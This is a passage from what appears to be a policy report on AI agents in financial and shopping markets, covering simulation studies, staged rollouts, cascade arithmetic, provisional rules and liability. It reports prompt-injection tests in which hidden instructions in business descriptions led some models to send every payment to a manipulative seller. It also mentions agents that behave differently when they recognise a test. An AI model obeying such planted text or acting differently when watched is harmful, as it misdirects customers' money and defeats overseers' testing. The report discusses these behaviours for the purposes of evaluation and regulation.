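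The researchers tried two kinds of AI investor. Q-learning programs learn by trial and error, estimating what each action pays and adjusting the estimate after every round. They coordinated well, all withdrawing when θ was below about 0.56 and all staying when it was higher. The researchers then made θ the probability that the fund paid anything, which left the average return unchanged. After this change, the programs withdrew far too often, even when staying was clearly better on average.

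This happened because a program that stops trying an action also stops learning about it. With θ at 0.8, staying is worth 1.6 on average. Each total loss lowers the program's estimate by 10%, so five unlucky losses in a row reduce it from 1.6 to about 0.94, below the certain payment of 1. The program then withdraws and rarely gets the results that would correct its estimate. The researchers call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark about a cat that burns itself once and never sits on a stove again, even a cold one.

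The other investors were copies of a language model, DeepSeek's R1, which reasoned about a written description of the fund. The added risk hardly affected them. But when the best choice depended on what the others did, the copies disagreed, even though they had identical instructions and the researchers had set the model to minimise randomness. Some expected everyone to stay, while others assumed withdrawing was as likely as staying. When each investor instead received a slightly different private estimate of θ, they all expected one another to follow a threshold rule, and their withdrawals closely matched the theory.

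### Whether AI traders follow the crowd

Herding means ignoring one's own information to follow other traders. Hansen and Lee (2026), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, took an earlier experiment on financial professionals and repeated it with four language models. Traders bought or sold an asset worth either 0 or 100. Each trader saw the earlier trades and a private signal that was right 70% of the time.

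In one version, the trader knew that news had affected the asset, but the market maker setting the price did not. The price therefore reacted too little to earlier trades, and following the crowd could be profitable. The models acted on their own signals in 97% of decisions and never herded, whereas the professionals had acted on theirs in 51% and herded in about 6%.

The models sometimes ignored the crowd when they should have followed it. In one round, four of the six earlier traders had bought, one had sold and one had not traded, and the price was 62. When a model considered what it would do with a bad signal, it used only that signal to value the asset at 30 and chose to sell. With the trading history included, the asset was worth 83 on average, so the model should have bought. Herding would have been the most profitable choice in 37% of the models' decisions.

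The models herded in 47% of cases when Hansen and Lee prompted them to make profit-maximising decisions, so a small change in instructions can reverse the reassuring result. Hansen and Lee also colour-coded the signals. The models followed their signals 98.5% of the time when green meant good news and red meant bad. Swapping the colours cut this to 51%, and in a quarter of decisions the models bought on bad news and sold on good news. The four models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

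### More capable models may act more alike

Traders can make similar mistakes without copying one another. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios. After removing the part of each decision that responded to the gap between the asset's price and its true value, they found that what remained was more alike in pairs of more capable models. Having the same developer made no significant difference, so using agents from several companies may add less diversity than a regulator expects.

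The earlier formula for agents with spending caps also applies here. For the average across N agents, whose remaining behaviour has variance σ² and correlation ρ, it gives a variance of:

V = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ² / N

Only the second term shrinks as N grows. Ross and colleagues estimated σ² at 0.021 and ρσ² at 0.010, so the variance of the average cannot fall below 0.010, however many agents are added. With ten agents it is about 0.011, compared with 0.002 if the agents were independent.

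The link with capability is less certain than the arithmetic. The seven models form 21 pairs, but each model appears in six of them, so one unusual model could strongly affect the result. The researchers also do not know why capable models act alike, though similar training data or similar training to please human users could explain it.

They then simulated a market in which language models gradually replaced traders who bought and sold at random. When the models received accurate information, the price followed the asset's true value more closely as their share grew. In another version, every model read eight comments per round claiming that the value signal was 25–30% too high. When all the traders in that version were language models, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with only random traders.

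Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable model in this test, traded in the right direction only 42% of the time when it was given false comments. With neutral comments, every trade by every model moved the price towards its true value. However, the false comments told the models to trade on the lower estimate, so the result may partly measure obedience. The market simulations also used few runs (five per condition without the comments and three with them) and were not designed to isolate the effect of capability. They show that shared false information can be dangerous, but the claim that better models make markets riskier also depends on the separate comparison of seven models.

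### Why the simulations disagree

The studies gave their agents different kinds of information, which may explain much of the disagreement.

| Simulation | What the agents knew | What the language models did |
|---|---|---|
| Anand and colleagues, common information | The same facts, with the best choice depending on others | Split between withdrawing and staying |
| Anand and colleagues, private information | Slightly different estimates | Followed a common threshold rule |
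| Hansen and Lee, ordinary prompt | Private signals and earlier trades | Mostly followed their own signals |
| Hansen and Lee, prompt to maximise profit | Private signals and earlier trades | Often followed the crowd |
| Ross and colleagues, neutral comments | A useful estimate of value | Moved the price towards the true value |
| Ross and colleagues, false comments | The same estimate and the same false claims | Often traded in the wrong direction together |

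Agents seem most likely to act together when they all receive information that points to one action. They may diverge when their information is private, or when shared information doesn't make the best action clear. To test this explanation, researchers would have to vary both whether information is shared and how clearly it points to one action, in one market with the same models.

Two other studies fit this explanation. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) found that language models generally priced an asset close to its underlying value. In *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes, 2025), groups of six models forecast prices over 50 rounds, and each round's price depended on their forecasts. The older GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models reproduced broad patterns from human experiments but varied less than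 people did. Prices can be steady because traders share a sensible view, but that agreement becomes dangerous if the view is wrong.

A calm simulation is therefore weak evidence that a real market would stay calm. A simulated crash is more informative, because it identifies a combination of agents and conditions that investigators can examine in a more realistic trial. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) and its partners are working on the simulations that Breeden mentioned. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) will compare language models with rule-based programs as managers of investment portfolios, and look for conditions that make their decisions more or less alike. The project had not reported results as of June 2026.

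### A simulated shopping market

Simulations can also reveal bad incentives outside finance. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, describes a simulated market in which assistant agents shop for customers and other agents represent businesses. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. An assistant searches for suppliers, asks about prices and services, receives offers and pays for one. The researchers knew what every customer wanted, so they could calculate how close each purchase came to the best available deal.

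With an ideal search system, some models came close to the best possible result. But increasing the number of search results from 3 to 100 reduced customers' total benefit by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (which the researchers had set to reason as little as possible) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most assistants contacted only a few businesses, however many they found.

The assistants also chose the first offer they received in 60–100% of cases and almost never chose the third, which gave the fastest business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. A business in such a market would gain more by answering faster than by lowering its price. Testing an assistant with one supplier at a time could not reveal this bias, because the assistant would never have to choose between offers.

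The marketplace could collect offers for a few seconds and show them to the assistant together, much as a batch auction removes the advantage of a slightly faster trader. Researchers could test this in Bansal and colleagues' simulator before any customer used it. However, the simulated businesses did not learn from earlier rounds, so the experiment showed that they had an incentive to compete on speed, but not how far that competition would go.

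The researchers also had businesses add false awards, invented reviews, scare stories or hidden instructions to their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these, while some other models sent every payment to the manipulative business when its description contained hidden instructions. A marketplace operator that tested only the strongest model would underestimate the danger to customers using weaker ones.

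### Releasing to a few users first

Real users do things that nobody includes in a simulation, so developers also need to watch a system in ordinary use. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million crashed, disrupting airlines, hospitals and banks. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many computers could not start properly to receive the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand.

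Before the outage, CrowdStrike released new versions of its software in stages, but it sent the data the software used to identify threats to everyone at once. The faulty update contained only such data, and it passed CrowdStrike's automatic checks because the checking program had a bug. If CrowdStrike had sent the update to 1% of the affected computers first and waited, about 85,000 would have crashed. It later began releasing these data updates in stages too.

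An AI agent's behaviour can change without a new model if a developer alters its instructions, the tools it can use or the data it reads. Each such change needs its own staged rollout if it could affect many users.

Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large part of the web, had a different problem on 18 November 2025. According to its account of the outage, engineers were gradually changing how a group of databases handled permissions. The change caused some of the databases to put duplicate entries into a file that helped identify automated visitors. Cloudflare's systems sent this file across the whole network every few minutes. The duplicates pushed the file over a limit in the software that read it, and the software failed. Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours.

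A staged rollout limits how many parts of a system change, but not how far their output spreads. In one network failure, databases were being changed in stages, but the file they produced went to the whole network. At first the network failed and recovered repeatedly, depending on whether a changed or unchanged database had produced the latest file, and staff suspected an attack. Similarly, if a pricing agent serves 1% of shops but every other agent copies its prices, an error can reach the whole market during the first stage. The developer should therefore count everyone who uses the agent's output, including those who aren't its customers.

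AI developers also choose early users for reasons other than size. In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations so they could find and fix weaknesses in important software before similar tools became common. In September 2026 OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to a limited group of organisations and planned wider access within days, according to its announcement *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). OpenAI also limited what most people could do with the model by making the public version refuse advanced requests about cyberattacks.

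Restricted releases give defenders time and keep dangerous abilities away from some attackers. They reveal less about ordinary use, because the chosen organisations differ from the public in skills and intentions. A few days may also be too short to include a market panic, a holiday rush or another rare condition in which agents behave differently.

### What a clean trial proves

Suppose an agent completes 3,000 independent trial runs without failing. If its true failure rate were 0.1%, the chance of this result would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. In general, *n* runs without a failure give an upper limit on the failure rate of roughly 3/*n* at the same confidence. To show that the rate is below 0.001%, the developer would need about 300,000 such runs.

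An agent that handles a million tasks a day could fail 1,000 of them and still meet the 0.1% failure limit. Whether this is acceptable depends on what each failure does and whether people can undo it.

The calculation also depends on the runs being independent. If the 3,000 runs consist of 100 agents in each of 30 simulated markets, and all the agents in a market succeed or fail together, the developer has only 30 independent results. The upper limit on the failure rate then rises from 0.1% to 9.5%. To reduce it, the developer would have to create more markets with different news, prices and participants, rather than run more agents in the same 30.

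A clean trial also provides no evidence about how agents will behave in conditions it did not include. An agent that behaves differently when it recognises a test can pass any number of runs. Another may be safe among older systems but fail once most of the agents around it are copies of itself.

### Why small stages miss interaction

If 1% of the agents in a market are new and agents meet at random, about 100 in every million meetings (1% of 1%) are between two new agents. At full release, every meeting is between two new agents, so a 100-fold increase in the new agents' share produces a 10,000-fold increase in meetings between them.

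The same arithmetic can hide a cascade. Imagine that each failing agent sends a harmful message to 20 others, and that the message causes every new agent it reaches to fail but does not affect older ones. At a share of 1%, each failure causes an average of 0.2 further failures, those cause 0.04 more, and so on. The average cascade contains 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + ... = 1.25 agents. If *s* is the new agents' share, the average size is:

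1 / (1 − 20s)

This holds only while 20*s* is below 1. Above that point, each failure causes more than one further failure on average, and the cascade can keep growing until it runs out of new agents.

| Share of agents that are new | Random pairs in which both are new | Further failures caused by each failure | Average cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.2 | 1.25 agents |
| 2% | 0.04% | 0.4 | 1.7 agents |
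| 4% | 0.16% | 0.8 | 5 agents |
| 6% | 0.36% | 1.2 | Can run away |
| 10% | 1% | 2 | Can run away |

A developer that goes from 1% to 10% after a clean first stage would cross the 5% threshold in one step. Even above the threshold, many cascades die out early by chance. At a 6% share, about two-thirds of first failures would die out this way, so a developer could see two or three harmless incidents and wrongly conclude that the next would be harmless too.

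A harmful message would rarely affect every new agent it reached. If it affected one in four, the threshold would be 20% instead of 5%. But real agents do not meet at random, and agents that deal mostly with their own kind could have a cascade even if they made up a much smaller share of all agents.

### Designs that could help

A developer can test new agents together instead of scattering them among older ones. In a market of a million agents, the first 10,000 new ones could trade only with one another in a closed section. Every interaction would then be between new agents, as at full release, but no more than 10,000 could fail. The developer would still need a trial that mixes new and older agents, because agents that work well together may fail when they meet older systems.

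Developers should record which failures caused others, as well as counting them. In the example, 100 initial failures at a share of 1% would directly cause about 20 more. The developer could infer that each failure causes 0.2 further failures and that the danger begins near 5%. Five initial failures would be expected to cause only one more, too few for a reliable estimate. The developer could get more evidence by deliberately introducing harmless errors in the closed section and watching how far they spread.

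The next stages should be small, such as 2%, 3% and 4%, and each should last long enough for a cascade to become visible. If agents check their messages once a day, a cascade of five steps takes about five days, and a one-day stage would miss most of it. The developer also has to keep the old system ready to take over, because discovering a cascade is of little use if nobody can withdraw the new agents.

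No rollout schedule can make this example safe at full release, when each failure would cause 20 more, so the developer would have to reduce that number. If better checks on incoming messages cut the chance of a message causing a failure to below 5%, each failure would cause fewer than one more on average, even when every agent was new. Limiting each agent to fewer contacts would also help, but if every message still caused a failure, even two contacts would be too many.

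Rival developers can cross a threshold together without any of them noticing. If five companies each release agents to 1.2% of a market, and one message can disable all of those agents, 6% of the market is vulnerable. Each company sees only its own small, cautious first stage. Ross and colleagues found that capable models from different companies can act alike, which makes this more plausible, though they did not study harmful messages. The marketplace, which can see all five releases, could add up the shares of agents that fail the same tests and delay the next release when the total approaches 5%.

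## Rules that expire or must be revised

A check before each stage of a rollout gives a developer a chance to change the system. Legislators and regulators can build similar checks into their rules, so that a mistaken limit does not stay in force only because nobody revised it.

### Four kinds of provisional rule

A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless somebody renews it. A review clause keeps the rule in force but requires somebody to examine it by a set date or after a specified event. A pilot rule applies for a limited trial period, usually with a duty to collect data. In experimentalist governance, several bodies pursue a common goal by different methods, compare their results, revise the goal and repeat the cycle.

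| Kind of rule | What happens if nobody acts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | The rule ends | The American ban on certain assault weapons, which lapsed after ten years |
| Review clause | The rule continues | American air quality standards, due for review every five years |
| Pilot rule | The trial ends and the earlier rule usually returns | A two-year test of wider price steps for small companies' shares |
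| Experimentalist governance | Local rules continue until the next comparison | Private standards for sustainable forestry |

Sabel and Zeitlin (2011), in *Experimentalism in Transnational Governance*, divide the experimentalist cycle into four steps:

1. Central and local bodies, together with outside groups that have a stake, set broad goals and agree how to measure progress.
2. The local bodies have wide discretion over how to pursue the goals.
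3. In return, they report their results regularly, and their peers compare these with the results of other methods.
4. The participants periodically revise the goals, the measures and the procedures in light of the comparison.

Suppose ten marketplaces for AI agents agree to keep losses from mistaken purchases below 0.1% of sales. One delays payments, another caps each agent's spending, and a third requires approval for large orders. After six months they compare losses and sales. If the cap halved losses while the delay drove customers away, other marketplaces could adopt the cap. They might also find that a few losses were ruinous even though the average was only 0.1%, and change the measure. But the marketplaces chose their own methods and have different customers, so the comparison would be weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

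Sabel and Zeitlin, in *Experimentalist governance*, recommend the cycle for problems whose precise goals and methods people can discover only by working on them. They find it in European regulation of energy, medicines and data privacy, among other fields. They admit that several international versions were too new to know how well they would work. Participants who see a problem very differently may never agree on the first goals, and one powerful participant may be able to block everyone else's proposals.

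### What an expiry date can change

Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, points out that temporary and permanent laws differ only in what happens if the legislature does nothing. The difference matters because passing any law takes a lot of effort. He expects temporary laws to work better than permanent ones when legislators are very uncertain. Legislators can decide again later with more information, and after a frightening event they can act at once without committing themselves permanently. Lobbyists also have more reason to be honest, since they will need the same legislators' support at renewal.

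Gersen adds that these advantages could disappear if legislators examine a law less carefully because it is temporary. If the law was right the first time, having to renew it wastes effort and gives its opponents an easy chance to end it.

A simple calculation combines these points. Let *p* be the probability that a rule is a mistake, and *a* the extra chance that an expiry date removes a mistaken rule, beyond the chance of ordinary repeal. Let *b* be the chance that a good rule lapses, H the harm from keeping a bad rule, G the benefit lost with a good one, and *c* the cost of the renewal process. An expiry date is worthwhile when:

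p × a × H > (1 − p) × b × G + c

If H and G are both 100, *a* is 0.5, *b* is 0.1 and *c* is 5, the expiry date is worthwhile when the chance of a mistake is above 25%. These figures are invented, and *a* is the hardest to estimate. Kysar (2011) argues that sunset clauses do not tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* models renewal and concludes that it depends on whether key legislators can accept the underlying permanent policy, rather than on the temporary policy itself. Legislators might then renew a bad rule because they dislike the alternative more. If *a* is close to zero, an expiry date has almost no benefit to offset its drawbacks.

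### Planning to learn

An expiry date makes people reconsider a rule, but it does not give them new evidence. *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010) therefore looks for programmes that commit both to re-evaluating a rule and to gathering new evidence for the re-evaluation, a combination it calls planned adaptation. Of 32 American initiatives to revise existing rules, only five qualified. In six other cases, agencies had promised reviews every few years, but the study could not confirm that any had taken place. Some agencies changed rules without studying their effects. The highway safety agency published a series of studies of its rules, but its staff could not recall anyone using them to change the rules.

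Air pollution is the most developed of the five cases. The law requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its standards for six pollutants every five years. Scientists first assess the evidence, and officials then decide whether to change the standard. Congress also paid for extra research on airborne particles, and a ten-year programme focused on the questions the next reviews would raise. The agency first regulated visible smoke, then particles under 10 micrometres across, and later those under 2.5, as studies linked smaller particles more strongly with illness. It often missed the five-year deadline and began several reviews only after opponents sued.

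In aviation safety, the National Transportation Safety Board keeps investigators ready to examine every civil aviation accident, rather than following a fixed cycle. Congress made the board independent in 1975, after a public dispute over cargo doors that had failed in flight on some DC-10s. In all five programmes, the people who assess the evidence are separate from those who change the rule.

### The pilot that lasted ten years

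The SEC approved the first American circuit breakers as a pilot in 1988. In January 1997, it approved higher thresholds for one year and promised to work out a way to re-evaluate them at least annually. The thresholds failed that October, before the approval expired.

The 2012 pilot of the present circuit-breaker thresholds was due to end with the pilot for price bands on individual shares. After the SEC made the price bands permanent in April 2019, the exchanges gave the circuit breakers their own expiry date of October 2019. They then postponed it to October 2020, then to October 2021, and then to March 2022. NYSE Chicago extended its version again to April 2022, according to a later filing with the SEC.

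For almost eight years the pilot produced no evidence about halts, because the market never fell far enough to cause one. According to NYSE's proposal in the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change* (2021), the S&P 500 had dropped at least 7% between one day's close and the next day's low only 16 times since 1962. If such days came at random, a one-year pilot would have about a 76% chance of including none. The actual chance is higher because these days cluster, as they did in March 2020.

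The four halts that month finally tested the rules and revealed several faults. For example, about 5,000 options trades went through after the halts had begun, and the exchanges had to cancel them. CME also raised its overnight limit on falls in share-index futures from 5% to 7%, to match the stock market's first threshold. The SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022) called the evidence on whether the halts had calmed the market "not conclusive", though it reported no sign of harm. The SEC nevertheless made NYSE's rule permanent on 16 March 2022, two days before it was due to expire.

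Most of this learning came from the halts, but the expiry date gave the SEC bargaining power. Because NYSE needed approval to keep the circuit breaker, the SEC had more influence than it would have had over a rule that was already permanent. NYSE first proposed a permanent rule without any continuing assessment of whether its design was still right. The SEC opened proceedings over the omission in September 2021, and in February 2022 NYSE added a duty to review the rule.

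### A withdrawal within four trading days

China's regulator suspended its stock market circuit breaker on the fourth trading day, after the breaker had closed the market twice. The regulator could see that something was badly wrong without waiting for an expiry date, but four days were too few to show which feature was at fault. If the regulator had replaced only the closure after a 7% fall with a second 15-minute halt, the next sharp fall would have tested whether the threat of closure had caused the panic.

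China's quick withdrawal of its circuit breaker protected investors from more market closures, but it left people with only two days of data to argue over. A subcommittee advising the SEC still cited China's experience in 2016 when it recommended raising the first American threshold from 7% to 10%. The exchanges rejected the idea after studying trading in March 2020.

### An experiment with a planned end

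The SEC's tick size pilot was much better designed for learning. A tick is the smallest permitted step between prices, normally one cent for American shares. Supporters hoped wider ticks would encourage market makers to trade the shares of small companies. In June 2014 the SEC ordered the exchanges and FINRA to design a trial, and it approved their plan in May 2015, according to the *Assessment of the Plan to Implement a Tick Size Pilot Program* (2018).

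FINRA's *Tick Size Pilot Program* describes a trial that began in October 2016 and was to last two years. A control group kept its existing ticks (minimum price steps), and three test groups had about 400 securities each. Traders had to quote prices for the first test group in five-cent steps, but could still trade at prices in between. The other two test groups had stricter conditions. Because the organisers assigned securities to the groups at random, later differences between the groups were probably due to the ticks.

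According to FINRA figures quoted by the broker Themis Trading, the gap between quoted buying and selling prices grew substantially in every test group compared with the control group. If the gap widens from two cents to five, an investor buying 1,000 shares pays about $15 more, measured from the midpoint. Traders displayed more shares, but the average trade did not grow significantly. *Does the Tick Size Affect Stock Prices?* (Pachare and Rainer, 2018) found no significant change in the test companies' share prices when the groups were announced, a result that reflects what investors expected of the pilot rather than its later effects.

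Johnson (2018), in *Lessons From the Tick Size Pilot*, calls the pilot a failure and cites estimates that it cost investors between $350 million and $900 million. It did fail as a policy, but the experiment gave a fairly clear answer because it used random groups, and it would have done so without an expiry date. The date limited the cost, since the wider ticks ended automatically unless somebody made a case for keeping them. The trading conditions ended on 28 September 2018, but the exchanges continued to collect data for another six months (Markets Media, *SEC to End Tick Size Pilot Sep 28*, 2018), so researchers could also observe the return to the old rule.

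### Revising rules for AI

Two recent AI laws contain review clauses. As adopted in 2024, the EU's AI Act requires the European Commission to consider each year whether to change the lists of high-risk uses and prohibited practices. The Commission's power to amend the high-risk list lasts five years but, unlike a power under the usual sunset clause, renews automatically unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) requires a state department to recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definitions that determine which developers the law covers, but the legislature can ignore the recommendation.

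The EU has already revised its Act outside these reviews. The Omnibus, the package of amendments that postponed the duties for high-risk systems, took effect six days before the main duties were due to apply, so nobody could have learned how well they worked. The Commission had argued that the technical standards companies needed were not ready, which is evidence about preparation rather than safety. According to the *National Law Review*, the Omnibus also tightened the law by banning, from December 2026, AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material.

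Companies revise their own rules more easily. Anthropic, an AI developer, has a Responsible Scaling Policy for managing the risks of increasingly capable models. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy also relies on published risk reports, which could help outsiders learn more. But Anthropic both made the pledge and decided when to change it, whereas McCray and colleagues' five programmes separate assessment from decision.

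### Whether revision weakens rules

Regulators can loosen a provisional rule as easily as they can tighten it, and the Environmental Protection Agency has done both after its reviews. Loosening is sometimes right, but regulators may also do it because of lobbying or competition, when nobody has learned anything new about the harm the rule prevents. A legislature can reduce this risk by requiring an independent body to publish its evidence before any change.

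The effect of a missed review also depends on whether the expiry date applies to a restriction or a permission. If a regulator caps an agent's spending at $1,000 and the cap expires without renewal, the protection disappears. The regulator could instead make $1,000 the permanent default and allow $5,000 for six months at a time, renewable only if customers dispute fewer than 0.5% of payments. If officials then miss the deadline, the lower cap returns. Firms that want the higher cap would have a reason to press for the review rather than hope it is missed. However, a safe and useful permission may lapse because the regulator is short of staff.

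### Firms that wait for the rules to settle

A rule that may soon change gives firms a reason to delay spending on compliance. Suppose a firm needs a $1 million system to comply, and expects $300,000 in fines if it waits a year. If the rule is permanent, waiting costs $1.3 million, so the firm should build the system now. If the rule has a 50% chance of lapsing after a year, waiting costs $800,000 on average, which is less than building now.

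McCray and colleagues suggest firms may even prefer a poor but stable rule to a better one that keeps changing. The tick size pilot supports their concern. Johnson thinks rewriting software for it probably cost the industry hundreds of millions of dollars, on top of investors' losses.

Regulators can reduce the waste by keeping the rules about what firms must build the same and revising only the numbers. For example, changing the first American halt threshold from 7% to 10% would probably require little new software. A regulator of AI agents could permanently require payment systems that can enforce a spending cap, and revise only the amount of the cap. The firm's $1 million system would then remain useful after each revision.

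### Data that only firms hold

A review is not much use if the firms being reviewed choose what the reviewers see. After the Hugging Face incident, for example, OpenAI asked the outside investigators to examine only one week. Regulators can make reporting a condition of permission, which is the third step in Sabel and Zeitlin's cycle. Gersen's argument about repeated dealings then applies, because a firm that hides failures risks losing its permission at the next renewal.

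The threat of losing its permission deters a firm from hiding failures only if the regulator has a reasonable chance of discovering them. If hiding failures saves a firm $1 million and losing its permission would cost $10 million, the chance of discovery has to exceed 10%. The regulator could compare the firm's reports with customer complaints and bank records. It would also need investigators with access to the agents' logs, much as the transportation board has people ready to examine a crash.

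### Reviews that start automatically

AI companies now release new models every few weeks, so a yearly review may examine agents that hardly anyone still uses. An automatic trigger instead starts a review after a specified event. Under the permanent American rule on market-wide circuit breakers, the exchanges must report to the SEC within six months of any market-wide halt. They must also review the circuit breaker after the market falls 5%, and whenever an exchange changes how it reopens trading after a halt. The 5% trigger is useful because it covers near misses, which are more common than halts.

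For AI agents, a review could start when a new model runs more than a tenth of the agents in a marketplace, when the number of agents doubles, or when disputed payments reach twice their usual rate. A trigger that is too sensitive would waste the reviewers' time. If 200 marketplaces each have a 1% chance of crossing the threshold by accident each month, the regulator can expect two unnecessary reviews a month.

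Triggers based on sudden events can also miss gradual change. The points thresholds of the 1990s, for example, slowly became more sensitive, and no sudden event would have started a review of them. A regulator should therefore also keep a fixed review date.

A review that starts promptly may still be slow. If developers release a model every six weeks, four more will appear before a six-month report is due. The trigger could therefore also impose a temporary limit, such as returning agents from the $5,000 cap to $1,000 until the review is finished. Deployers would then have a reason to under-report disputes, so the trigger should rely on complaints that customers make directly to their banks.

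## Liability for harm instead of rules made in advance

Somebody still has to choose the first limit in a provisional rule. Liability leaves that choice to the deployer and makes it pay for the harm its agents cause. Suppose a purchasing agent has a 2% chance each year of causing other people a $1 million loss, and a $5,000 check would halve that chance. A deployer that expects to pay for the loss has a reason to add the check, because it would reduce those payments by an average of $10,000 a year. The regulator does not need to know what the check costs or what might go wrong, but a court has to establish afterwards what happened, who caused it and how large the loss was.

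Under liability, the deployer, rather than the rule-maker, has to forecast failures. A deployer that cannot imagine a particular failure will not pay for a remedy specific to it, but may still pay for a spending cap or a kill switch, which limit the damages it would owe whatever the failure.

### When liability works better than regulation

The economist Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) lists four considerations for choosing between liability and rules made in advance: whether private parties or regulators know more about the risk, whether those responsible could pay for the harm, whether they would face a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. Liability does poorly on most of these when the harm comes from interacting agents.

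A deployer usually knows its own agent's tasks, tools and past mistakes better than a regulator does. But it knows little about its rivals' agents, and a marketplace operator that sees every order may know more than either of them. The deployer's knowledge is therefore a good reason to rely on liability for faults inside one agent, but a weak reason to rely on it for a crash caused by many agents selling at once.

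A more serious problem is that deployers may be unable to pay for the harm they cause. If a deployer has assets of $1 million and its agents have a 1% chance of causing $50 million of harm, the expected harm is $500,000. But the deployer can lose only what it owns, so its expected payment is $10,000, and it would refuse to spend $50,000 on a precaution that removed the danger. Interaction between agents makes this mismatch more likely, because a small firm's agent can start a cascade that causes far more harm than the firm can pay for.

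Victims may also fail to sue. A million people who each lose $5 have little reason to sue separately, and some victims never learn whose agent harmed them. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) summarises reports that Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible for the July attack. If victims succeed in only a quarter of cases, the deployer pays an average of $25 for each $100 loss. A court could make up the difference by awarding four times the loss, but only if it knew how many victims never came forward.

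Liability costs less to run than inspection when harm is rare, because courts act only after somebody is hurt, while inspectors must be paid every year. This advantage shrinks when harm results from a cascade across many systems, because the cause is expensive to trace. Regulators needed months to explain the flash crash, even though they could demand the records. A private victim of a cascade involving 50 deployers' agents might have to obtain logs from 50 defendants, each with a reason to blame the others.

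*A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) concludes that using both liability and regulation is generally better than using either alone. In its formal model, regulation falls short because the regulator lacks perfect information, and liability falls short because some injurers escape a lawsuit or cannot pay in full. For AI agents, a regulator could require every deployer to keep logs and set a spending cap, while liability would give those with riskier agents a reason to take further precautions.

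### Harm that no single agent causes

Most claims for accidental harm depend on negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care against harm that a sensible person would have foreseen. If an agent passed every test when run alone, its deployer can argue that nobody could have foreseen what it would do among thousands of others. This defence is strongest for the systems that regulators cannot predict either. A court can weaken it by requiring only that the *kind* of harm was foreseeable, not the sequence of events that led to it. After the flash crash, for example, a firm would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen trading programs all selling together.

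Causation is hard to establish when several agents contribute to a harm. Courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's act. Suppose a market crashes if at least 8 of 10 agents sell. If exactly 8 sell, removing any one of them would have prevented the crash, so each counts as a cause. If all 10 sell, removing any one would not have prevented it, so none counts as a cause under this test. Each deployer's defence therefore improves as more agents sell. Courts can instead ask whether an agent contributed substantially, but they then have to decide how to divide the damages among ten contributors.

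A victim also has to know whom to sue. The account that placed an order may belong to an agent that received the task from another agent. Unless each agent has an identifier that leads back to a deployer, the victim may be unable to trace the order any further.

### Five deployers and one loss

Even if a court identifies every deployer, dividing the damages among them can remove their reason to be careful. In *Moral Hazard in Teams*, the economist Bengt Holmström (1982) examined the underlying problem of free riding, where each member of a team relies on the others' effort. Border's lecture notes on the model, *Moral hazard in teams*, explain that when only the team's total output is visible, pay can depend only on that total. If the members also divide exactly what they produce, their shares have to add up to one.

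Let *x* be the output, *aᵢ* member *i*'s effort, *vᵢ* the cost of that effort and *sᵢ* the member's share of any extra output. Efficient effort and the effort a selfish member chooses satisfy different conditions:

Efficient: ∂x/∂aᵢ = vᵢ′(aᵢ)

Selfish: sᵢ × ∂x/∂aᵢ = vᵢ′(aᵢ)

The two agree only if *sᵢ* is 1 for every member, which is impossible when the shares add up to 1 and there is more than one member.

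The same reasoning applies to a shared loss. Suppose five deployers' agents together cause an expected harm of 200, and each deployer can reduce it by 40 by taking a precaution that costs 20. All five precautions are worthwhile, but the court sees only the total harm.

| Each deployer pays | Its saving from its own precaution | Deployers that take precautions | Expected harm | Cost of precautions |
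|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the harm | 8 | None | 200 | 0 |
| The whole harm | 40 | All five | 0 | 100 |

If the five deployers share liability equally, each would spend 20 on precautions to save 8, so none takes them. If each must pay for the whole harm, all five take precautions and the total cost falls from 200 to 100. But together they would then pay five times any harm that occurred. In this example the precautions prevent all the harm, so the deployers never make these excess payments. If accidents costing 50 were unavoidable, they would pay 250.

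The excess should not go to the victims, because they would then profit from being harmed. In Holmström's model, a principal outside the team fills the corresponding role by running a payment scheme that does not balance. For AI agents, the excess could go to the state or to a marketplace that holds a deposit from each deployer.

Payments this large could also drive out useful agents. With unavoidable harm of 50, each deployer would expect to pay 50 in damages and 20 for its precaution. A deployer whose agents earned 60 would leave rather than pay 70, although it added only 30 in costs, 10 in harm and 20 in precautions. Holmström's solution also assumes that people care only about averages and don't fear ruin. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, showed that it does not generally work for people who dislike risk. His "massacre" contract, which does balance, punishes all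 but one member after a bad result. It succeeds in more cases than other balanced schemes, but a court would struggle to justify sparing one careless deployer.

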